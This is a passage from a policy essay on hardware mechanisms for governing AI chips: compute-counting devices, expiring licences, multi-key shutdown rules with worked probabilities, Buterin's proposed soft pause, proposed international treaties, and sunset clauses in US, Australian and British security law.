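As with attested reports, a developer could try to restart the count, here by loading a half-trained model as "data". To prevent this, the unit would hash incoming data and accept large amounts only if an auditor had certified the data as human-made, or if the hash was at least three months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP through such restarts. But developers now train models partly on text generated by other models, which an auditor could not certify as human-made.

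The count has other gaps. Petrie and Aarne assume that each unit can measure its chip's operations by using counters, reading the code or measuring power use, but Kimpson and colleagues found that power use gives only a rough estimate. The record also omits work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts at writing reasoning examples for a model to learn from. A developer could train several models below the limit and combine them into one system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests stricter limits to allow for this, which would also restrict developers who weren't trying to evade the rule.

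### What leaves the device

A unit that only enforces the limit doesn't have to report anything. If a regulator wants evidence, the units can combine their records and release only the conclusion. For example, three groups of chips might contribute to one model:

| Record | Content | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Work by each group | 4 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The units |
| Total for the model | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The units |
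| Signed certificate | "Less than 10²⁶ FLOP" | The regulator |

This works only for rules that a program can check. If the rule were that a model must be "safe", a person might have to read the detailed records. Some versions of the design would also reveal more in normal use. In one, units ask an outside authority for permission before they connect, which shows the authority how large each cluster is. In another, every unit regularly sends an "all OK" signal so that inspectors can investigate any unit that stops sending it.

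In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) proposed that the units should also work with a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out. New rules would arrive by broadcast, and a unit could work out its location from signed satellite signals without replying. This would protect the owner from covert surveillance through that link. However, the authorities would receive no certificates or "all OK" signals, so they would have to trust the enclosure or send inspectors.

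### Security, cost and development time

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips.

| Option | Security | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Probably weak against a skilled owner with physical access; can verify past work but not enforce rules | Fastest | Owners can run other software |
| Firmware update | Harder to replace than software, but open to some physical attacks | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Makers must sign the firmware, and outsiders can't easily audit their chips |
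| Added hardware | Depends on the enclosure; easier to disconnect than built-in parts | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Data-centre operators must cooperate |
| Hardware built into new chips | Strongest | 3.7–7.9 years | Chip makers must redesign their products |

The last estimate includes one to four years to change the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for frontier work. Petrie and Aarne had wanted FlexHEGs in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres then being planned.

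They estimate that a project by outside engineers, based on a modified network card and a tamper-evident enclosure, would cost $10 million to $100 million, but they do not give a price for each option. Their labour estimates for the project's four parts total from about 40 to more than 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. They suggest that operators might accept 1 to 2 percent higher costs in normal circumstances, or 5 percent if regulations required it.

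How secure the enclosure must be depends on whether the device is meant to verify a treaty or enforce it. An enclosure that merely shows tampering may be enough for verification, because a government that wants to appear compliant has to worry about inspectors finding a broken seal. A broken seal wouldn't deter a government that openly abandons the treaty, so enforcement would require an enclosure that destroys the chip before an attacker can disable the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break today's best enclosures, though they don't know how much it would cost per chip. Longview Philanthropy, a funder of this research, thinks that governments willing to attack the chips openly probably can't be stopped. The case for using FlexHEGs to verify a treaty is therefore much stronger than the case for using them to force a major power to keep it.

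### Expiring licences and limits on links

Simpler devices could enforce some rules without reading the chip's data. O'Gara and colleagues describe an offline licence, a signed permission that runs out after a set amount of computing. The chip then stops or slows down until its owner gets a new one. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) adds a limit, fixed in the hardware, that no licence can exceed.

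Expiry works better than a stop command because an owner can block a command from reaching the chip but can't forge a renewal. Choosing how long a licence should last is difficult. With a three-month licence, an owner of 10,000 B200s could ignore a new limit and perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU's threshold, before the chips stopped. Shorter licences reduce how much computation an owner could do this way, but they make more work for honest operators and leave them less time to fix a failed renewal.

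Another approach limits the links between chips. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer groups chips that can exchange data quickly only with one another. Under an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to, and a regulator sets how many it may join. Both make large training runs harder without revealing the code or data. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass results between supposedly separate clusters. Training methods that need less communication also weaken the limits, and a fixed set makes broken chips hard to replace.

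These devices give their controllers very different powers:

| Device | What it observes | What its controller could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's identity and reply time | Learn roughly where the chip is |
| Fixed set | Which chips are connected | Very little after the sale |
| Adjustable cap | Which chips are connected | Reduce the size of an owner's cluster |
| Expiring licence | Time or work done | Stop a chosen owner's chips by refusing renewal |
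| FlexHEG with compulsory updates | Potentially all data entering and leaving the chip | Impose any rule that the guarantee processor can check |

### The privacy argument

The main privacy argument for FlexHEGs is that nobody needs to monitor a chip that can't be used to break the rules. The early memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) says that local checks would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. In Dalrymple's original vision, the authorities would not know who owned a chip or where it was. The American think tank IFP similarly argues that governments now have to choose between too little oversight and intrusive oversight, and that verification hardware would give them a third option.

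Eight months after the memo, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concluded that key parts of this vision were probably infeasible for early versions. For example, a unit can't detect malicious intent, because someone looking for software flaws might want to repair or exploit them. No one could justify fully trusting the enclosure and its software until they had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally and would need a list of owners and addresses.

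Chips without the units also require records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects older chips to remain in use for a long transition, and recommends tracking the ownership or supply of chips, with inspections where necessary. The 2025 report expects an international agreement to involve monitoring chip factories and keeping a database of all powerful AI chips. FlexHEGs would not replace the registry, and probably not the inspectors, but they would still protect privacy because inspectors could check seals and serial numbers without seeing a company's models or its customers' conversations.

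### The power to change the rules

The ability to update the rules keeps them current, but it also makes the device dangerous. The 2025 report acknowledges that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices". An update could lower the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP by changing one number, and a licensing rule could stop a single company's chips. With only a location check, a government would need new firmware or hardware to do the same, or would have to seize the chips.

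One far-reaching rule suggested in Dalrymple's talk would require a tradable token, like a taxi medallion, to run an advanced AI agent, with perhaps 50,000 tokens worldwide. This might prevent a dangerous surge in the number of agents, but whoever set the number of tokens would control how much work AI could do everywhere.

The 2025 report answers that FlexHEGs used only for verification would give states no coercive power they don't already have. This is largely true if owners can refuse updates and keep using their chips. A government could still order owners to install a checking program and punish those who refused. The hardware would make the resulting reports much harder to fake, which would make any such order more effective, including a bad one. But owners would know about the order and could challenge it in court, which is harder to do once a chip has stopped working.

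Dalrymple proposes that the rules be public, apart from confidential material such as the questions in a safety test. There would be no secret command to shut down a data centre, and no update could turn the unit into a covert surveillance tool. However, outsiders would find it hard to confirm that nobody had approved a secret update. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a keyholder never signed an update would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key.

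To prevent abuse by a single authority, several independent keyholders would have to approve each update. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for a new program than for a small change to a number within an agreed range. An update could also change who may sign later ones. Dalrymple sees this as an advantage, because a scheme that one country started could become international without new chips. However, it could also let a majority of keyholders remove the others.

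An update could also permanently forbid certain future rules. This would require precise definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and a firmware layer that nobody could ever change. Any bug in that layer would be permanent too. The 2025 report describes this as infeasible for early versions and expresses doubt that those in power would choose to limit themselves.

A more modest safeguard is a baseline of permitted uses that nobody can revoke, which the report compares to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence had expired could still work in a small cluster or run approved models. The baseline would have to allow enough to protect owners, but not so much that the rules achieved little. The authorities also couldn't withdraw approval from a model covered by the baseline if it later proved dangerous.

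The 2025 report gives three months as an example of the interval between compulsory updates, while Dalrymple suggests that rules might change as often as every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. Ten minutes is far too short for outsiders to study a new program before it takes effect. A faulty update, or one signed with stolen keys, could disable chips around the world before anyone could react. Petrie and Aarne's separate approval levels could make this safer if emergency signers were able to pause large training runs but not install new code.

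### What exists so far

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one early prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but it is far from the full design. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) notes that devices for enforcing rules remain largely policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build.

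Funding has been small compared with the cost of AI data centres. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, including $1.2 million for the engineering firm Amodo Design, $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil and $461,000 for TamperSec. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy offered another $2 million to $10 million for work on chip security and verification, including for an organisation dedicated to building FlexHEGs. IFP has proposed a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype for industry to develop further.

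Engineers have made more progress on individual parts. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), researchers presented tests of a method that uses commercially available products to destroy a GPU when someone tampers with it. DoD's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a US defence project to develop a secure GPU prototype, though the project aims to protect the chip's owner, not to enforce rules on them. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, encrypts all the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. A FlexHEG would need similar encryption, but Nvidia's system is meant to protect customers' data and has no guarantee processor that outside parties can jointly update.

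## Dividing control among several states and keyholders

Hiding an owner's code and data does not stop a government from switching off the owner's chips. Some designers therefore want to split control among several parties so that none can act alone.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less advanced AI chip the company sold in China. According to TRT World, the regulator justified the summons by saying that US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

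The regulator was right about the lawmakers, since Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. But a bill to require trackers suggests, if anything, that the chips did not already have them. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* reports that Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to control them remotely. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the regulator does not appear to have published any evidence of a backdoor or the results of its inquiry.

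Within two weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A year later they let in a few of the more powerful H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its US licence, but had to keep most outside mainland China. By November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026).

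Fear of a kill switch is only one possible reason for these restrictions. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, and *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who saw the H200 purchases as temporary relief from a shortage of training capacity. Beijing would therefore have had a motive to raise the suspicion even if it did not believe it. Still, a buyer cannot easily prove that a complex foreign chip has no hidden off switch, so the worry would remain even if the chip never sent any data home.

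The US government already has power over other countries' AI without any device in the chip. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the government justified the November 2026 licence rule for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries by declaring that they posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Faisal reports that Congress is close to barring sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. These measures affect future sales, whereas a shutdown command would disable chips that the buyer had already paid for and come to depend on.

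Nvidia opposes such commands too. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor that let the government read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor undermined users' confidence. The government had divided each chip's key between two custodians, but both were US federal agencies, so the division offered little protection to anyone who distrusted the US government.

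### How multi-key approval works

Multi-key approval requires signatures from at least k of n independent keyholders before an action can proceed. Each chip stores the public keys of all n keyholders and carries out an order only if at least k of the signatures are valid.

Suppose there are three keyholders, and a hacker or a government has a 10 percent chance of capturing each one and making it sign an abusive order. In a real emergency, each has an 80 percent chance of signing in time. If the keyholders are independent, the chance of getting at least k signatures is:

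P = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here p is the probability that one keyholder signs, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders from n. For example, an attacker can capture exactly two of three keyholders in three ways, each with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent. Adding the 0.1 percent chance of capturing all three gives a 2.8 percent chance of capturing at least two.

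| Signatures needed | Chance of misuse | Chance that emergency action succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 51.2% |

Requiring all three signatures makes misuse very unlikely, but the keyholders would then fail to act in almost half of real emergencies. Requiring two signatures out of three is a much better compromise. Adding keyholders can reduce both risks further. With three signatures required out of five, the chance of misuse falls to 0.9 percent and the chance of successful action rises to 94.2 percent.

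The 10 and 80 percent figures are only illustrations, and the keyholders are probably less independent than the calculation assumes. Three international bodies might use the same signing device, hire the same contractor or depend on the same government for funding. Suppose each keyholder's risk of capture is still 10 percent, but half of it comes from a single event that captures all three, such as a flaw in shared software. The chance of misuse then rises from 0.1 to 5.0 percent if the rule requires three signatures, and from 2.8 to 5.8 percent if it requires two. If the three were always captured together, the risk would be 10 percent under any of the rules.

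Some correlation between keyholders' decisions can help in an emergency. Under a three-signature rule, three keyholders who always reached the same decision would act 80 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent if they decided independently. But they would also make the same mistakes, so a designer gains more protection by choosing keyholders with different equipment, funders and allies than by adding another member of the same alliance. No choice of keyholders helps if an attacker finds a flaw in the program that checks signatures on the chip, because the attacker then needs no keys.

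### Stopping chips or letting them continue

The effect of a signature rule depends on what the chips do when nobody signs. Under a stop rule, they run until enough keyholders order them to stop, while under a continue rule, they stop unless enough keyholders regularly permit them to continue. If permission requires k of n signatures, any n − k + 1 keyholders can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

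The next table uses the same probabilities. It assumes that a captured keyholder will try to cause a needless shutdown, and that in an emergency each keyholder has an 80 percent chance of signing the stop order or withholding permission.

| Rule | Who can stop the chips | Chance of a malicious shutdown | Chance that the chips stop in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if all three sign | All three together | 0.1% | 51.2% |
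| Stop if two sign | Any two | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| Continue if two sign | Any two | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| Continue only if all three sign | Any one | 27.1% | 99.2% |

Requiring three signatures could therefore make a system very hard to shut down or very easy, depending on which rule it uses.

Like an expiring licence, a continue rule is harder for owners to evade than a stop order. However, it also turns ordinary accidents into shutdowns. Suppose each of three bodies misses a weekly deadline once in 1,000 weeks because of a power cut, a lost key or a strike. If the chips need all three signatures, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is:

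1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14 percent

With two signatures out of three, it is about 0.02 percent. A grace period of a few days would reduce both figures but also delay a real emergency stop.

### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a continue rule for the world's industrial AI hardware in his January 2025 blog post *d/acc*. His first choice for regulating AI is legal liability for the harm it causes. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

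A trusted component in each machine would let the machine keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military affiliation. Consumer devices would be exempt.

Each body might sign a message that names no device, such as "week 23 of 2027", and every machine would accept the same three signatures. The bodies could not renew one owner's machines without renewing everyone's, and they would not need to know who owned the machines or where they were. Buterin suggests that machines could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter.

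This design addresses the fear of selective shutdown that China raised over the H20, because the United States could not switch off Chinese data centres without switching off its own. Buterin also wants to make it hard to exempt armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. He expects strong resistance to extending the scheme to consumer devices, because having to go online every week would be a nuisance.

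But because the scheme needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could halt all the machines by refusing to sign. On the figures above, an attacker has a 27.1 percent chance of capturing at least one body. A body could also demand concessions in return for its signature. A government that owned many of the machines would hesitate to encourage a body to withhold its signature, since its own machines would stop too, but one that owned few, or had hidden some outside the scheme, would have less to lose.

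Buterin argues that the ability to pause computing would do developers little harm until a critical moment. This holds only if all three bodies are reliable and honest. The all-or-nothing rule would also prevent the bodies from sparing essential services. Nvidia says its GPUs are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Such equipment might be exempt as small-scale hardware, but a hospital program running in a large data centre would stop with everything else.

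Requiring two signatures out of three would remove each body's veto and keep the protection against selective shutdown. The chance of stopping the machines in an emergency would fall from 99.2 to 89.6 percent, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. Either version would also need a permanent ban on signatures that name a device. Otherwise, whoever approved software updates could bring back selective shutdown.

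Buterin calls the pause a stopgap, since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the gains would offset a tenfold cut in compute in about two years and a hundredfold cut in about four. The pause would probably slow this progress too, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

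### Institutions that could share control

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival states could come to trust FlexHEGs. They propose an international body to set a common standard, oversee production and run the registry. National intelligence agencies would look for cheating and report it to this body.

If two rival blocs couldn't agree on one design, each might build its own processor to the same specification. Every FlexHEG would contain both processors and would lock down if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to cheat. Countries outside the blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. Aarne and Petrie think the idea would still be workable if overhead rose from, for example, 5 to 10 percent.

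This arrangement is a continue rule with two keyholders, so each bloc has a veto. A bloc could lock the other's chips by secretly designing its own processor to give wrong answers on command. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring either consensus among designated approvers or a supermajority to change the rules. They also consider extending existing rules when the parties disagree. Without an extension, a state might be able to stop the chips by blocking the renewal of expiring rules.

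The research group MIRI proposes a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Clusters larger than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

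The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council. With only two members, each could block any decision that needed a majority. The council could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must agree to a change, so the coalition can respond quickly.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also by MIRI researchers, would spread the votes more widely. It would set up an agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats, and a conference with one vote per country would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so no permanent member would have a veto, unlike in the Security Council. The quorum would be ten, so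 as few as six votes could confirm a new limit on training.

The agency's director-general could also act alone to change the limit for 30 days if a delay would create a security risk. This allows a fast response, but it lets one person make an important decision. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval would be automatic if the agency did not respond within 30 days. But the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked, so it could delay a project indefinitely. A member state could appeal to the director-general or the council if the delay was excessive.

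A neutral technical operator would have a smaller role. It might time chips' replies to location checks or broadcast the weekly signatures, but it would have no say in the rules. CSET's proposed third-party operator would not qualify, because a US agency would certify it. A neutral operator could not forge a keyholder's signature, but under a continue rule it could stop the chips by failing to deliver one. It would mostly lose this power if there were several operators in different countries, each able to deliver all the signatures. Each operator's host country and funders could still put pressure on it, because it would need buildings, staff and money.

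### Leaving the agreement, or joining it without chips

How easily a state can leave the agreement depends on the technology. If the agreement relies on meters and inspections, the state can send the inspectors home and keep using its chips. If each chip needs its own licence, the other keyholders can let the licences for that state's chips lapse. Under Buterin's scheme, a state that left would keep receiving the same weekly signatures as everyone else, because the signing bodies could not withhold them from one state alone.

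MIRI's draft treaty would also create a legal deterrent to leaving. Only parties to the treaty could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence, so the remaining members would no longer recognize a departing state's right to do so. They would also commit to supporting reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in countries outside the treaty. The draft acknowledges that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it takes as a precedent, did not stop North Korea, a former member, from acquiring nuclear weapons.

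States without AI chips would have the most influence under the draft treaty. They would have the same vote in the conference as the great powers, and the council's ten elected members could outvote its five permanent ones. In the US–China-led version, these states would start without a council seat. Scher and colleagues would encourage them to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, Scher and colleagues would consider economic sanctions, so a country with no AI industry could be penalized for refusing rules it had no vote on.

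### When the great powers agree

Critics object that a coalition of great powers is itself a concentration of power. As rivals, the United States and China each have good reason to expose the other's cheating, but both would benefit from preventing other countries from catching up. Two keyholders can therefore be independent on one question and likely to agree on another, and requiring both signatures gives third countries little protection when the keyholders' interests coincide. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which also depends on a US–Chinese agreement, faces the same objection.

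Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current course is riskier. In their view, an unrestrained race could end in human extinction, or in a few people using AI for mass surveillance and repression. They also argue that the council would reflect the power that the United States and China already have over AI.

This reply is persuasive to someone who shares their view of the danger, but it compares the agreement with having no agreement, so it does not show that a council of two is better than a council of 15. The need for speed is a good reason to let a small group order a short pause, but permanent rules can wait for a wider vote. The promise to expand the council is not very reassuring either, because the two founders would decide whom to admit, and each new member would dilute their power.

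### China's position in late 2026

Chinese officials say they want broad participation in AI governance. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, in July 2026. At the launch conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI must not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". In August, *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报, argued that countries of every size should take an equal part in making the rules. It quoted President Xi Jinping as saying that AI development should be a symphony of global cooperation instead of one country's solo.

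On 27 November, the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published a more specific commentary, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (是说新语, 2026). It opposes imposing a single model of regulation or any country putting its own security above that of others. It also calls for firm safety limits and human control of AI, with important roles for the UN and WAICO. It recommends that countries build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health.

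These statements fit a broad council better than a coalition led by two powers. But a state that insists on choosing its own regulations is unlikely to let a foreign body stop its data centres. Control over AI chips is also among the most sensitive subjects the two countries could discuss, so under the commentary's approach they would reach it late. WAICO would probably not be an acceptable sole keyholder either, since Washington could distrust a Shanghai-based organisation as easily as Beijing distrusts an American one.

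China's official view of the danger is also mixed. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September China rejected what it saw as American "fearmongering" about AI destroying humanity. But in mid-November, an essay in *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the essay did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

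President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting added little detail. Such guardrails would fall far short of giving foreign keyholders a say over Chinese data centres. As China makes more of its own AI chips, a system with foreign keyholders would also need Chinese manufacturers to build in those keyholders' public keys, and Washington could not use its export rules to make them do so.

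## Expiry dates, reviews and legal limits

Dividing the keys among several parties determines who can use a power, but not how long they keep it. Lawmakers and chip designers have four main ways to limit that:

- A sunset clause ends the power on a set date unless the legislature actively renews it.
- A scheduled review requires someone to examine the power by a set date. The power continues unless somebody acts on the findings.
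- A conditional trigger ends the power when circumstances change, for example when an independent panel finds that the danger has passed. Much then depends on who appoints the panel.
- A technical expiry stores the end date in the chip, or in the keys that control it, so the power ends even if officials ignore the law.

Expiry dates and reviews can overlap. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) distinguishes a standard sunset, which has a fixed date, from a conditional one, which depends on an evaluation of the law. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes two procedures that the British Parliament uses to renew expiring powers. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve a renewal order. Under the negative procedure, the order takes effect unless either House objects in time, so a power can continue past its end date without any debate.

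### What a chip does after the date

A sunset clause protects chip owners by ending the authority's power over them on a set date, unlike the expiring licences described earlier, which end an owner's permission to use a chip.

Suppose a law lets an agency limit the size of training runs until the end of 2029, and every chip stores that date. On 1 January 2030, the chips could either run without the limit or stop working.

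If chips run freely once an agency's legal power to restrict them expires, the agency would have to persuade owners to install new firmware to continue illegally. This is a strong safeguard, but it makes mistakes hard to undo. If the legislature missed the renewal deadline and restored the power later, owners could refuse the update that reinstated the restrictions.

If the chips stop working when the legal power over them expires, every affected data centre would shut down, so lawmakers would be under heavy pressure to renew that power. This design keeps the limit on training in place, but the end date gives owners little protection against abuse.

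The choice also affects how an owner might cheat. An owner has a reason to set the chips' clocks forward if the chips will run freely after the date, or back if they will stop. Each chip would therefore need a protected clock or signed time messages from outside.

A renewable expiry date is a possible compromise. Each chip would accept a certificate, signed by two of three keyholders, that moved the date forward by at most a year. One keyholder could be a court that could sign only after a recorded vote. If nobody renewed the date in time, the chips would run without restrictions but would still accept a later certificate. Captured keyholders could then restore the power to restrict the chips without a vote, so designers might also build into the circuits a final date that no certificate could extend.

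### Section 215: renewals, reform and lapse

American surveillance law provides a long record of how sunset clauses work in practice. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the government ask a special court for an order to obtain "any tangible thing" for an intelligence investigation. Earlier law covered only four kinds of business records, including those of vehicle rental firms, and required specific facts linking the person in the records to a foreign power.

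Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, sets out what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Congress passes section 215, with an end date of 31 December 2005 |
| 2005–2011 | Congress extends it at least six times, for between a few weeks and four years |
| Summer 2013 | The press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) is collecting phone records in bulk under section 215 |
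| 1 June 2015 | Section 215 expires |
| 2 June 2015 | Congress passes the USA FREEDOM Act, which limits surveillance and revives the section until December 2019 |
| December 2019 | Congress extends it for three months |
| 15 March 2020 | Section 215 expires again |

All the extensions up to 2011 came before the public knew about the bulk collection. People learned of it from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, rather than from a renewal debate. After that, the deadline probably helped the reformers, because section 215 would expire unless its supporters could get a new law passed.

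The final lapse came without a clear decision to end the power. The House had passed a three-year extension with modest reforms a week earlier, but the two chambers never agreed on a text, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Congress had still not renewed the section a year later, though it still applied to investigations that had begun, and possible offences that had taken place, before the end date.

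### Section 702: a lapse with nine more months of collection

Congress added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It let agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Instead, a court approved the programme's rules for up to a year at a time. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Agencies also collected messages that Americans sent to targets, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could search these without a warrant.

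On 11 June 2026 the House failed to pass a short extension of section 702 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the authority expired the next day. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) attributes the loss of Democratic support to President Trump's choice of a loyalist as temporary head of the intelligence agencies.

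Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until their own end dates, and the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. The agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the sunset. Days before the lapse, Senator Cotton, who also introduced the Chip Security Act, and Senator Grassley asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. An end date in a statute achieves little if the executive can find another legal basis for the same activity.

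By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to restore section 702 through the annual defence bill, which may also carry the chip rules. Demand Progress announced in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) that it and 26 other groups opposed using the defence bill this way to restore section 702. They want an open debate, and many also want a warrant requirement.

Some evidence also favours sunsets. When Congress renewed section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's procedures for approving searches for Americans' data. The deadline gave Congress an occasion to do this. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, but it is hard to say how much of the overall fall resulted from the deadline.

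Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, sees the repeated renewals of section 702 as proof that sunsets improve deliberation. Lauenroth contrasts section 702 with the authorisations for military force that Congress passed in 2001 and 2002 without end dates. The paper argues that a sunset would almost certainly have narrowed the 2001 authorisation over time and removed the potential for future abuse of the 2002 one.

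### How often legislatures renew, and how carefully

There seems to be no overall count of how often legislatures renew temporary security laws. According to the foreword to a report by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), researchers have rarely studied sunset clauses seriously. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the Israeli temporary laws studied expired. But the study covered temporary laws of every kind, and lawmakers may find it easier to let an obscure regulation lapse than a power they associate with preventing attacks.

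Australia's experience with one such power is less encouraging. In 2003 its parliament let the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) question and detain people to gather intelligence about terrorism, and set a three-year limit to win the opposition's support. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) reports that a parliamentary committee then recommended renewing the power for five years, but parliament renewed it for ten. An independent monitor later made six recommendations to restrain the questioning power, and parliament adopted one.

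Australia's parliament extended ASIO's compulsory questioning regime in 2006, 2014, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025, according to the MP Hawke in *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025*. That bill proposed to remove the regime's end date. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* reports that in August 2026 parliament kept an end date but extended the questioning powers for three more years and widened them.

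British parliamentary debates on renewing temporary powers have often been brief. In 2003 only four members of the House of Lords spoke on whether to renew the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. In 2016 a Commons committee spent 32 minutes debating whether to renew another set of restrictions on suspects for five years. One member complained that nobody had explained how well the measures had worked.

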